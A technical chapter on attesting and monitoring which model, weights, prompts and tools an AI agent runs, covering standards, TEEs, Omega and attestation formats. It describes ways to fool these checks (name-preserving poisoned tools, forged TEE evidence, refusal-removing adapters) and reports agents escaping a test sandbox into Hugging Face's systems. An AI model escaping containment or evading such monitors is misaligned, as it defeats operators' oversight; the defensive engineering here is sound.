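Customers of a hosted model cannot hash its weights, but they can record everything on their own side, including the system prompt, tool definitions, agent code and the settings they send. For the provider's side, OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its guides to web security, offers a short set of controls in its Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS). The standard contains 191 testable requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 for settings such as critical infrastructure.

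The chapter *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, in its April 2026 text, contains four requirements for models that a provider manages. Three of them concern records and what to do without them:

| Control | Level | What an assessor verifies |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5.1 | 1 | An inventory lists the provider, endpoint, model identifier, version where available, and any fallback or routing relationships |
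| 3.5.3 | 2 | Logs contain the exact model identifier that the provider returned, or a note that it returned none |
| 3.5.4 | 3 | A high-assurance system stops, or waits for explicit approval, if the provider discloses too little about the model's identity or about changes |

The remaining control, 3.5.2, covers retesting after a change. OWASP warns that its numbering may change between versions, so a contract that cites a control should include the version.

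For a refund agent that uses Claude Opus 5.5, the inventory would list Anthropic, the web address the agent sends requests to, the model identifier and any fallback models, such as Opus 4.8. The log would then show which model answered each request.

Recording that a provider returned no identifier is also useful, because an empty field could mean either that the provider disclosed nothing or that the operator's logging failed. Someone investigating an incident months later could not tell which.

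These records cover only what the provider chooses to disclose, and a dishonest reseller can return the expected model name with every answer. A hospital or bank with a level 3 system therefore has to decide whether the provider's disclosures are good enough to keep using the system. For a system that drafts internal emails, the log is usually enough.

The same chapter is stricter for operators with their own copy of the model. At level 1, it requires signatures on weights, adapters, tokenizers, configurations and safety models. Software must check the signatures at admission and again on load, and reject anything unsigned or altered.

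### Checks before the model starts

*Admission* is the decision about whether a program may start on a machine or cluster. Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, which distributes programs across a group of machines and can apply rules to each one before starting it.

In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) built an example for a cluster with no outside connection. Its rules accept model weights only if they come from an internal store, are requested by digest and are signed with the operator's key. The rules also require a signed AI-BOM that declares an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Each test run tries to start seven programs, one with an acceptable model and six that break a rule. In a run on October 18, 2026, the cluster admitted the acceptable model and refused models with a missing or unrecognised signature, a signed model without an AI-BOM, and a correctly signed model whose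 AI-BOM declared a licence the site does not allow.

Testing the refusals is good practice, because a rule that admits everything looks like a working one until something it should reject arrives. However, the licence check depends on the person who filled in the inventory, and the cluster cannot verify the declared licence.

An operator could use the same mechanism to sign a statement that the configuration with root digest *R* passed its prompt-injection tests and to have the cluster refuse any agent whose configuration has no such statement. A developer who changed the system prompt would then have to rerun the tests before the agent could start.

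Files can change after they pass admission and before the server loads them. Suppose the software verifies the weights at 2:00, an intruder replaces a file at 2:05, and the server loads the replacement at 2:10. The server then runs the wrong model even though the check was accurate. Security engineers call this the *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap.

CoSAI recommends verifying the model again just before loading it from disk into memory. This shortens the gap between verification and loading, but if the software reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, the file can still change between the two reads. A better design hashes the same bytes it loads, or keeps the weights on storage that the agent's machine cannot write to.

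Linux also has a feature, fs-verity, that makes a file read-only and builds a Merkle tree over its contents. The system checks each block against the tree when it reads the block from disk, and returns an error if the block has changed. When opening the file, the operator needs to compare only the tree's final digest with the approved value. This protects the file as long as the operating system is sound.

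### Monitoring a running agent

Once the agent is running, the operator can watch for changes to its files. The simplest monitors recompute the digests on a schedule and report any difference. An hourly check can miss an intruder who replaces a prompt file for ten minutes and then restores it.

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) computes a file's digest when a program opens or runs the file, rather than on a schedule, and adds the digest to a list. An operator can have it cover the agent's prompts, adapters and weights as well as its programs. In a stricter mode, IMA also checks the file against an approved value and refuses access if it doesn't match.

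Containers allow a simpler test. The image is fixed, so a program in a running container that was not in the image is suspicious. *Drift detection* tools raise an alarm when such a program starts, and some can block it. The operator can instead make the container's file system read-only, which prevents many of these changes. Some legitimate software downloads packages when it starts, and its owner will have to download them when building the image instead to avoid constant alarms.

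Drift detection tools that look for new programs will miss a change to an AI agent's adapter or prompt, because both are data. An intruder could therefore load a malicious adapter into the approved serving software without starting a new program. The operator can prevent this by turning off runtime loading, or detect it by logging every request to load an adapter and checking each one against the manifest.

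Checking a file's digest also cannot detect a change to the copy of the weights on the GPU. Most servers use that copy once the model is loaded, so replacing the file has no effect until the next restart. An alarm when the file is replaced therefore gives the operator time to act before the altered model answers a request. But some software maps the file into memory without making a full copy, so later edits to the file may reach the running model.

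An intruder who controls the operating system can turn off the monitor or make it report approved values. Sending measurements promptly to another machine preserves the ones taken before the break-in. Checking whether the current measurements are genuine requires signed hardware evidence.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory can change without anyone writing to it. In an effect called *Rowhammer*, rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip flips some bits in neighbouring rows from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Researchers had known about the effect in ordinary computer memory for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA GPU.

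A single bit flip can do a lot of damage because of how computers store weights. In the common 16-bit format, five bits form an exponent that sets the size of the number. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies a weight of 0.5 by 65,536, which gives 32,768. A value that large can overwhelm everything else the layer computes.

The Toronto team produced eight bit flips in the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000 workstation card and used them against several well-known image classifiers. In the worst case, one flip reduced a model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. The weight file on disk would still have matched its digest, because the flips changed only the copy in GPU memory.

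The attack requires running code on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when a cloud company or a research group shares one card among several users. The card's error-correcting memory must also be off, as it is by default on the A6000. The team found no flips on an RTX 3080 or an A100, but this does not prove that those cards are immune. The experiment destroyed the models' accuracy, which users would soon notice. Steering an agent towards a particular wrong payment would be considerably harder, and these results do not show that it is possible.

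A more worrying follow-up from the Toronto group, *GPUBreach* (2026), used bit flips to corrupt the tables that determine which program may access which part of GPU memory. A successful attacker could then read and write another program's memory directly, without relying on a lucky flip in a useful weight.

The main defence is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit and detect two in the same group. On the A6000, turning it on slowed AI workloads by up to 10% and used 6.25% of the memory. NVIDIA recommended it in response to GPUHammer. ECC can fail when more bits flip together, but it corrects the single flips that ruined the image classifiers. It also counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise in that count is worth investigating even if a failing chip is a more likely cause than an attack. Operators can also remove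 the easiest route for the attack by not sharing their GPUs with strangers.

An operator could also hash the weights in GPU memory after loading and compare them later. This requires a separate reference hash for the loaded weights, because serving software often rearranges or converts them as it loads the original file. Each check would also use GPU time. For most operators, ECC has less overhead and works continuously.

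### Checking the configuration before the model runs

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested a check that runs just before an agent's model starts work. They simulated eight university-like organisations, each with five agents for tasks such as admissions and financial aid. A monitor outside the model checked the sender's key and certificate. It then compared the receiving agent's model, web-search tool and system-prompt digest with the values recorded at set-up, and refused the request if any differed.

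The tests used five agent models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. For each attack, Nguyen and Husain wrote five versions and ran each one three times on every model, for a planned 75 trials. Five judge models then voted on whether the monitor or the agent had stopped the attack.

| Change to the agent | Stopped without the configuration check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| A different model answers | 0% | 100% |
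| A poisoned version replaces the web-search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone adds a hidden instruction to the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The swapped model is the clearest case for checking the configuration directly. The replacement, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job, so nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap. The agent's key and certificate were unchanged, so every identity check passed. With the poisoned tool, the models often identified the instruction as harmful and refused to follow it, which explains the high figure without the check. Relying on such refusals is risky because they varied greatly between models.

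The 100% figures are unsurprising, because the monitor compares a value with the approved one and should always refuse when they differ. The experiment shows that the check was in the right place and worked with ordinary agents, but it did not test the check against attackers who try to imitate an approved value.

Such an attacker could get a poisoned search tool past the monitor by keeping the original module and function names, because the monitor identifies the tool by those names. A digest of the source code, as in Zhou's proposal, would catch the change. The model check probably relies on a name as well. GPT-4o-mini is a closed model, so Nguyen and Husain could not have hashed its weights, and the model and tool comparison together took only 0.2 microseconds, which is too little time to read a weight file. If a provider served different weights under the same name, the monitor would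 not detect the change.

The check also ran only once, when a request entered the simulated network. If the first agent passed the task to a second one, nobody checked the second agent's configuration. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment should repeat the check at each organisation. An operator could also run it before every model call, because it takes so little time, using digests that the operator's software computed when it loaded the files.

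The check and the rest of the system did not interfere with normal work. Agents completed 91% of harmless tasks without any of the protections and 92% with all of them, a difference that could easily be chance. All the checks for one request took about 174 microseconds, while a typical model call takes seconds. The system did not protect against prompt injection through the data an agent reads, because the approved configuration was still in place when the agent read the malicious text. About half of those attacks failed with or without the system.

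The main limitation is that the monitor ran in the same process as the agent and relied on the host to report accurately. Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package that lets a calling agent's host sign a report of the agent's model, tools and prompt for the organisation that receives the request. They did not use it in the experiments. The signature would prevent someone from altering the report in transit, but a compromised host could still sign a false one.

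## Proving what is running with remote attestation

A compromised host can sign a false report about its agent if it holds the signing key. Remote attestation moves the key into the processor, where the host's software should be unable to read it. The processor signs the measurements, and a remote party checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.

The measurements would be of little use if the intruder could alter the agent's memory afterwards. Attestation is therefore usually combined with a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the host should be unable to read or alter. On cloud servers, the TEE is often an entire virtual machine, called a *confidential virtual machine* (CVM). The cloud company can start and stop the CVM, but the processor encrypts its memory and prevents the company's software from changing it. AMD's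 version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX.

### From challenge to decision

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) provides the standard vocabulary. An *attester* produces evidence about itself, a *verifier* appraises the evidence, and a *relying party* acts on the result. In one of the document's examples, a bank refuses to transact with another system unless it knows that the system is in a good state.

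Suppose the refund agent runs in a CVM and asks a bank's payment service to send $400 to a customer. The CVM is the attester, the bank is the relying party, and the bank uses a separate attestation service as the verifier. The procedure has six steps:

1. The verifier creates a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before, and sends it to the agent's machine through the bank.
2. The machine collects its measurements. It took most of them while starting up, when it computed a digest of each component before running it and recorded the digest in a protected register.
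3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the nonce and the version of its own firmware. This report is the evidence.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with its *reference values*, which are the measurements it expects from approved components. The auditor who tested the refund agent supplied these values with the test report.
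5. The verifier sends the bank a signed result.
6. The bank decides whether to make the payment.

The result can be more detailed than a pass or a fail. The IETF's draft *Attestation Results* (2026) sorts a verifier's findings into tiers such as affirming, warning and contraindicated. A verifier can give the hardware and the software separate tiers, so the bank might learn that the agent's software matches but the processor's firmware is out of date. The bank could then allow a $20 refund and hold one for $400.

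The nonce prevents an intruder from reusing an old report. Without it, someone could save the agent's genuine report on Monday, replace the model on Tuesday and send Monday's report to the bank.

Even with a nonce, an intruder can forward the challenge to an untouched copy of the agent on another machine and present that machine's evidence as their own. To guard against this, the genuine machine creates a key pair inside its TEE and puts a digest of the public key in the signed report. The bank then encrypts its connection with the public key. The private key never leaves the TEE, so an intruder who forwards the evidence still cannot read the bank's messages.

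RFC 9334 also describes an arrangement in which the agent's machine obtains the result first and presents it to each service, as a traveller presents a passport. The bank then doesn't have to contact the verifier for every payment, but it does have to decide how old a result it will accept.

### How one register covers many components

A server loads many pieces of software, but a processor has only a few measurement registers. Each register therefore combines the digests of several components by the rule

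$$R_{\text{new}}=H(R_{\text{old}}\,\|\,H(\text{component}))$$

where *H* is a hash function and ∥ means joining two values end to end. Software can add a measurement to the register in this way, but it cannot set the register to a value of its choice. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts. A malicious program therefore cannot erase its own measurement, because the machine recorded the digest before the program ran.

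Real digests are too long to follow by hand, so the example below uses numbers under 97. The register starts at 0. A toy hash multiplies the old value by 10, adds the component's digest and keeps the remainder after division by 97. On the right, an intruder has replaced the weights.

| Component loaded | Approved digest | Register | Digest after the swap | Register after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
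| Serving software | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Weights | 45 | 68 | 46 | 69 |
| System prompt | 30 | 31 | 30 | 41 |

For the approved weights, 10 × 12 + 45 is 165, which leaves a remainder of 68. The system prompt is the same in both cases, but the final value is 41 instead of 31 because each step depends on the one before. The verifier can detect a difference from the final value alone.

To find out what differs, the verifier needs the machine's event log, which lists the components and their digests in loading order. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and checks that the result matches the signed register value. If an intruder edits the log to show the approved weights, the calculation gives 31, which does not match the 41 that the processor signed.

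The final value also depends on loading order. If the machine loaded the approved weights before the serving software, the value would be 91. If the loading order varies, the operator will get false alarms unless they make the order constant or compare the individual log entries.

The intruder could defeat the toy hash by writing a new system prompt with a digest of 20, which would bring the final value back to 31 and hide the swapped weights. Real hashes such as SHA-384 make such a prompt impractical to find.

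### Combining CPU and GPU evidence in Omega

A CVM protects the memory attached to the CPU, but a large language model usually runs on a GPU with its own memory. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential-computing mode to protect that memory and produces its own attestation report. The verifier then has to establish that the CPU and GPU reports belong together. Otherwise, a dishonest host could pair a genuine report from its CPU with one from a GPU in another building.

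*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that links the two. Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, using AMD's SEV-SNP and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The paper's example is a pair of agents that review sensitive employee data. One agent combines the company's own code with a model from an outside developer and an in-house adapter, so its user needs evidence about components from several suppliers.

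Omega builds up its evidence from the hardware. Before the CVM starts, the processor measures a small program called the trusted monitor. The monitor keeps a virtual version of a TPM, a chip with measurement registers like the one above. The monitor loads the firmware, which loads the operating system kernel. Omega measures both and continues only if the measurements match reference values stored in the monitor. The platform software then checks the GPU's report, which covers its identity, firmware version and confidential-computing capabilities, and sets up an encrypted channel between the GPU and the CVM.

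When a user sends a nonce, Omega creates a new key pair and asks the processor for a signed report. It supplies three items for the processor to include:

- the user's nonce, which shows that the report is new
- a digest of the GPU's report, which ties the GPU evidence to this CPU report
- a digest of Omega's public key, which ties the user's encrypted connection to this CVM

The user receives both reports, along with the public key and the virtual TPM's measurements. If someone substitutes another GPU report, its digest will not match the one the processor signed.

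The evidence so far does not identify the model. Omega fetches the agent's code, the model, any adapters and the agent's policy from a registry. Its attestation service computes a digest of each before first use and keeps the digests in protected memory. After each request, the service measures the input, the user's policy and the answer, and combines these measurements with the stored digests in a report for the user. The in-house adapter therefore has its own digest, and adding a different adapter to the approved weights changes the report.

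The processor measures the monitor directly, but Omega's attestation service computes the model's digest in software. If a bug made that service hash one file while the server loaded another, the processor would still sign the report. The user has reason to believe the model digest only after checking the measurements of the software that computed it.

Customers of a closed API cannot add this kind of attestation by themselves. The provider would have to run the model in a TEE and send evidence with its answers. It would also have to publish a reference value for the weights, or have an auditor confirm one.

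### Measured overheads and what the prototype lacked

Omega took about 25 seconds to attest everything from scratch. Averaged over 100 runs, the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Measuring one request's input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Omega can reuse the platform and model measurements, so most requests need only the last step.

The model takes longest because Omega has to read and hash the whole file. Most of the experiments used a version of Llama 3.1 8B that is about 8.5 gigabytes. If the attestation test used the same version, Omega hashed roughly half a gigabyte per second.

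Confidential computing also slowed the agents. An agent's turn took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, not counting the time for measurements. The GPU's confidential mode reduced the model's output rate by less than 3%, although the test sent only one request per second.

Omega started another agent inside an existing CVM in about a tenth of a second. The more obvious design gives every agent its own CVM, which took about 18 seconds to start. AMD's hardware also limits a server to around 500 CVMs, so under that design a company with thousands of short-lived agents would have to spread them across many machines.

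These figures come from an incomplete prototype. Omega's design uses hardware privilege levels to separate the monitor, the platform and the agents, so that a compromised agent cannot alter the measurements. Bodea and colleagues ran their evaluation without those levels and without the measured start-up. They estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to a task's duration, which seems negligible. But the experiments cannot show whether the complete system would keep a hostile agent away from the attestation software.

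The team also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to prove that a user who accepts the final report has received an answer computed by a genuine Omega instance in the requested configuration. The proof assumes that the CPU and GPU reports are sound and that Omega's connection to the registry is secure. It covers only the exchange of messages, so a programming error in Omega could still break the guarantee.

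### Three formats for AI evidence

Omega has its own report format. If every company did the same, a bank that deals with agents from hundreds of companies would need software to read hundreds of formats. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), an IETF standard, defines a common format for signed claims about a device or program. It has no claims specific to AI models, and three proposals from 2026 try to add them.

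| | EAT profile for AI agents | Attested Inference Receipt | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An agent, or a platform with several agents | One call to a model | An agent's run |
| Model | Identifier and digests of the weights and architecture | Name, version and digest of the weights | Provider, name, version and digest of the weights |
| Instructions and tools | Permitted APIs and a digest of the input policy | Digests of the request and the response | Digests of the policy and the record of tool calls |
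| Hardware in the current version | No particular platform | AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 |
| Status | Individual Internet-Draft, due to expire August 27, 2026 | Individual Internet-Draft, due to expire September 13, 2026 | Version 0.1, at the Linux Foundation since August 2026 |

An Internet-Draft is a proposal that anyone may submit to the IETF. It lapses after six months unless its authors replace it, and publication does not mean that the IETF has endorsed it.

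*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes claims that an agent could present before it gains access to a protected service. A token can contain nested parts for several agents and for each agent's models. If the refund agent used a language model to choose actions and a small classifier to screen messages, each model would have its own identifier and digest. A verifier could then accept the language model and reject the classifier.

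Some of the proposed claims are harder to verify than a digest. A machine can hash the weights it loads, but it cannot determine from them which dataset a developer used or how long the operator keeps customer data. The token can show who made these statements, but the relying party has to decide whether to believe them. For a closed model behind an API, the draft instead uses an identifier that the verifier can match against an endorsement from the provider. The draft leaves prompts and tools as possible future additions, so a token with only the current claims could stay the same after someone edited the refund agent's system prompt.

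*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes that the software running the model in a TEE sign a separate receipt after each call. The receipt links the digest of the weights to digests of the request and the response. If a customer disputed a refund decision months later, an auditor with the original messages could recompute their digests and confirm which weights produced the decision. The request digest would also reveal a changed system prompt, as long as the agent's code sends the prompt with each request.

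An agent may call its model many times in one task, but AIR does not link those calls into a chain. Each receipt has a sequence number, so an auditor can notice a missing receipt, but the numbering restarts whenever the software does. AIR also has no separate field for adapters or GPU evidence, so an auditor would have to get these from other records.

The signature on an AIR receipt does not by itself show that the signing key came from a TEE. Tsyrulnikov warns that someone could present a receipt from one machine with attestation evidence from another. The receipt includes only a digest of the machine's attestation document, so to know which program signed the receipt, an auditor has to obtain the document separately and check that it contains the signing key.

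Cyntrisec, Tsyrulnikov's company, wrote both the software that issues receipts and two programs that verify them. Independent versions would be better evidence that other developers can implement the draft correctly.

TRACE (2026), short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, covers more of an agent's activity. Its example record, for a payment-processing agent, contains a digest of the model's weights, a measurement of the CVM, a digest of the policy, the data's classification, the number of tool calls and a digest of their transcript. It also contains the verifier's result and a link to a public log, both of which AIR leaves to other systems.

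The model in the example is Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because its weights are closed, only Anthropic could supply the digest.

OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on August 25 that it would provide neutral governance for the specification. The foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this figure does not measure how many organisations use TRACE.

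TRACE is still unsettled. Announcements from the foundation and from OPAQUE (2026) named CoSAI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later learned that both organisations had removed every mention of CoSAI. TRACE's developers also warned in June that the format might change in incompatible ways before version 1.0. An operator can use TRACE for trials, but a contract that requires TRACE records should specify the version.

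The EAT profile is the closest fit for the bank deciding whether to approve a payment, because it describes the agent before the agent acts. AIR and TRACE are more useful for investigating afterwards. All three depend on the same underlying procedure, so a bank could build its checks on the processor's own evidence now and adopt a common format once one is established.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

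A match, like a valid signature, does not show that the components are safe, as Tsyrulnikov acknowledges for his own format. Omega's design lists model attestation as a defence against backdoors (hidden behaviour that a special input triggers). This defence works if an attacker replaces a sound model with a backdoored one. It fails if the developer's original file already contained the backdoor, because the user would have approved that file's digest and every later check would succeed.

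OPAQUE cites a July 2026 incident as a reason to adopt TRACE. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls remained in force. Attested records could have helped investigators establish that. But attestation would not have stopped the agents. OpenAI had reduced some of the models' safeguards for the test, so the agents might have matched their intended configuration throughout.

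Omega therefore also checks an agent's actions. Software outside the agent compares each tool call with a policy, which can restrict the tools, their arguments and the number of calls. For the refund agent, a rule could allow one refund per request and require a person to approve any refund above $100. This would limit the damage if the approved model followed a malicious instruction in a customer's message.

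Measurements also describe a component as it was when the machine loaded it. Bodea and colleagues state that they do not try to defend against components that an attacker compromises after Omega has validated them. Loading an adapter later changes the register only if the software measures the adapter, and a bit flip in GPU memory does not change the register at all.

The *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes attestation at launch as well established but continuous attestation at runtime as "largely undefined". It proposes extending the evidence to cover a program's integrity and behaviour while it runs. For now, a bank that repeats its challenge every minute gets a fresh signature each time, but the signed measurements may still date from start-up.

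Attestation evidence does not cover settings that nobody measures. Suppose the refund agent's container reads its sampling temperature from a value the host passes in at launch. Someone could raise the temperature from 0 to 1.5, making the agent's decisions much more erratic, without changing the digests of the container or the weights. To make such a change detectable, the operator can have the measured software compute the manifest's root digest *R* from the settings in use and add it to a register. A verifier that expects the approved *R* will then detect the change.

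Outside tools pose a similar problem because they run on other people's machines. Omega is designed to measure and authenticate each tool before an agent relies on it. This requires the tool's owner to provide evidence, and many owners will not have the hardware or a reason to do so.

### Trust in the manufacturer and physical attacks

Every step relies on the chip's manufacturer. AMD, for example, certifies the keys its processors use to sign reports, and the bank cannot physically inspect a remote processor. An attacker who obtains one of these keys can sign any measurements. TRACE records are portable between cloud companies, but each one still depends on the manufacturer whose hardware signed the evidence.

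In 2025, researchers demonstrated two attacks that let someone with physical access to a server defeat these protections with inexpensive equipment. Both used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. *Battering RAM*, from a team led by KU Leuven, used a $50 interposer on servers with DDR4 memory. It gave the team access to memory that AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's older SGX technology should have protected.

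*TEE.fail*, from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, extended this kind of attack to newer servers with DDR5 memory. The attack requires physical access, control of the host's operating system and equipment costing less than $1,000. The team extracted attestation keys from an Intel server and used them to forge TDX evidence. They also showed that an attacker could combine forged CPU evidence with a genuine NVIDIA report to convince a customer that an unprotected model was running under protection.

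A forged report of this kind passes all of the bank's checks, because the attacker can insert the bank's nonce, the approved measurements and their own public key, and the signature will be valid. Binding the GPU's report to the CPU's does not help when the attacker can sign the CPU's report.

AMD and Intel replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this type, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. NVIDIA said physical security could reduce the risk. Omega's design does not cover physical attacks either, and AIR provides no way to revoke a compromised platform.

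These replies are more reassuring when the agent runs in a large cloud company's data centre, where guards and access records make it hard to install an interposer unnoticed. Attestation also still protects against an intruder who attacks over the network. The replies are less reassuring when the agent's operator keeps the server in its own office, because the operator has physical access and is also the party whose claims the bank wants to check. A processor's report does not normally show where the machine is, so the bank needs separate evidence of its location, such as a signed statement from the cloud company. For large payments, the bank can also require approval from a person whose authority does not depend on the agent's machine.

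## Keeping attestation valid when the agent changes

Suppose a bank's verifier appraises the refund agent at 9:00 and finds that every measurement matches its reference value. At 9:01 the operator replaces the agent's model. The signature on the 9:00 evidence is still valid, because it depends only on the signed text and the key, and neither has changed. But the text describes a configuration the agent no longer uses. So besides checking the signature, the bank has to consider how old the evidence is and what may have changed since.

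### Four attestation states

An agent's *attestation state* is what a relying party may currently conclude from the agent's attestation. Four states cover most decisions. Their names are shorthand and do not come from a standard.

- *Valid*: the evidence matched the reference values, it is recent enough for the action in question, and the bank knows of no relevant change since.
- *Stale*: the evidence matched when the verifier checked it, but it has become too old or the bank has learned of a change.
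- *Failed*: the verifier rejected the evidence, for instance because a measurement matched no reference value.
- *Absent*: the bank has no evidence, or the evidence leaves out the component that matters.

| Event | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence passes the bank's age limit | Valid | Stale |
| The operator announces a new model | Valid | Stale |
| New evidence matches an approved configuration | Stale, failed or absent | Valid |
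| New evidence shows an unapproved model | Any | Failed |
| The auditor withdraws approval of a version with a newly found flaw | Valid | Failed |
| The agent moves to a machine that cannot produce evidence | Valid | Absent |
| The operator or an intruder changes the model without telling the bank | Valid | Valid |

The last row is the dangerous case. The state is the bank's conclusion, so an agent that changes without the bank knowing stays "valid" until the evidence expires or the bank asks for more.

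The same evidence can be valid for one purpose and stale or absent for another. A bank might accept hour-old evidence for a $20 refund but treat it as stale for a $400 one. Evidence that covers only the hardware and weights is valid for those but counts as absent for the system prompt.

If the operator installs a new model during a routine update before the auditor has approved it, the next attestation check fails even though nobody has done anything malicious. To avoid this, the operator can have the new configuration tested and its reference values sent to the verifier before installing it. The verifier then accepts both the old and new values while the operator updates its machines one by one. Afterwards, the verifier should delete the old values. Otherwise, an intruder could reinstall the old version, with any flaws that the update fixed, and still pass the check.

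### Fresh evidence over an open connection

An agent may keep its connection to the bank open for hours. The connection normally uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic, and begins with a *handshake*, in which the two sides authenticate and agree on keys. If the bank checks the agent's evidence only during the handshake, it will miss a model change an hour later. Jiang and Wang point out that the agent can also change between one connection and a later one that resumes it.

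Under their draft, the fresh evidence that the bank can demand before a high-impact operation must cover both the machine and the agent and belong to the current connection. A future protocol should also make this possible without a complete new handshake, so that the check does not interrupt the agent's work. The draft leaves the mechanism open, but for a $400 refund it could work like this:

1. The agent asks for the refund over the open connection.
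2. The bank sends a nonce over the same connection.
3. The agent's machine signs a report that contains its current measurements, the nonce and a value that both ends compute from the connection's secret keys.
4. The verifier checks the report, and the bank pays or refuses. The connection stays open either way.

The value in step 3 ties the report to one connection, so an intruder cannot take a report from an untouched copy of the agent and reuse it on their own connection.

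Jiang and Wang's draft has lapsed, but a document from the IETF's SEAT working group includes its use case. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols* (Mihalcea, 2026) cites the draft and gives starting a payment as an example of a high-impact action. Its wording is stricter because the agent has to present fresh evidence before it acts, whereas Jiang and Wang require only that the other side be able to obtain it. The document also stresses tying the evidence to the connection, and cites CVE-2026-33697 as an example of what attackers can exploit when that tie is missing.

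The working group has not yet settled on a protocol. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page lists a use-case document revised on September 15, 2026, and several competing proposals for the mechanism. One of them, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, builds on an existing TLS feature that lets either side authenticate again over an open connection. For now, a bank and an operator that want such checks have to agree on their own message exchange.

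Even a finished protocol would leave the time-of-check to time-of-use gap described earlier. Mihalcea writes that frequent attestation can shorten this gap but not close it. A better solution would let the bank confirm in advance that the agent can change only in ways the bank accepts. According to the document, no current system is known to guarantee this.

A new signature can cover measurements taken at start-up, so the measured software also has to record a new digest every time it loads a model or an adapter. Otherwise, even fresh evidence won't show that a running agent's model was swapped.

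### The model's name in an access token

Many services rely on OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, and never handle a processor's evidence directly. An authorization server checks an application and issues it an *access token*. The application presents the token to a service, such as the bank's payment system, until the token expires. The application may also receive a *refresh token*, which usually lasts longer and lets it get new access tokens without asking the user again.

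A company can run thousands of agents under one OAuth identity, so the payment system cannot tell the agents apart or see which model each one uses. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that each agent give the authorization server signed evidence about itself when it requests a token. An attester, usually the agent platform's own control software that starts and stops the agents, issues this evidence.

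The evidence must contain an identifier for the individual agent. Two optional claims describe what the agent runs on:

- `agent_model` contains an identifier for the agent's primary model and, if the attester wishes, a version.
- `agent_runtime` can contain an Entity Attestation Token with evidence from the hardware.

The authorization server can copy the model claim into the access token, where the payment system can read it. The server uses the runtime claim for its own decisions and by default does not pass it on.

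In McGuinness's worked example, an assistant manages issues in a project tracker. The tracker lets the assistant edit issues only if its model, a fictional one called Atlas, is at version 7 or later. With an older version, the assistant can only read them. This rule is easy to enforce, but it assumes that newer models are safer. The customer's agent described earlier became much easier to attack after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, but it would have satisfied a minimum-version rule. A list of tested versions would be a better condition than a minimum version.

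When the operator changes the primary model, the existing evidence no longer describes the agent, and the attester must issue fresh evidence before the agent obtains any more tokens. The agent's identifier stays the same, which keeps its audit trail continuous. But any permissions and spending limits the bank has attached to the identifier also carry over to the new model unless the bank checks the model claim too.

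Under the rule's exception for routing and fallback, an agent may send individual operations to other models without new evidence, because the claim describes the agent's configuration and not each answer. The exception is practical, since an agent that used a small model to summarise documents would otherwise need new evidence many times an hour. But it also means a token can list one model while another makes the decision. After a flagged request moves a Claude Code session from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, for example, the configured primary model is arguably still Opus 5.5, so the profile would not clearly require new evidence even if Opus 4.8 did all the remaining work. Notion's replacement of Fable 5 looks more like a change of primary model.

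The model claim also covers only part of the configuration. It has no field for a digest, and the profile does not require fresh evidence after a change to the system prompt, the tools, an adapter or the filters. An operator could load an adapter that removes the model's refusals and keep using a model claim that is still accurate. The Entity Attestation Token in the runtime claim could carry digests of these components, if the parties agree on which ones to include.

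How far anyone should believe the claims depends on the attester. McGuinness distinguishes three tiers:

- In *platform self-attestation*, the company that runs the agent describes its own agent. The payment system must not treat the description as independently verified.
- In *hardware-rooted attestation*, the attester includes evidence from a trusted execution environment, so claims about the runtime rest on the processor's signature.
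- In *independent attestation*, the attester is separate from the platform. A company might attest agents that it runs on someone else's platform, for instance.

The second and third tiers solve different problems. Hardware evidence can confirm which program is running, but it confirms the model only if that program measured the weights. An independent attester has less reason to lie, but it still needs a way to find out which model the platform is using. A bank that wants strong assurance would look for an independent attester that relies on hardware evidence.

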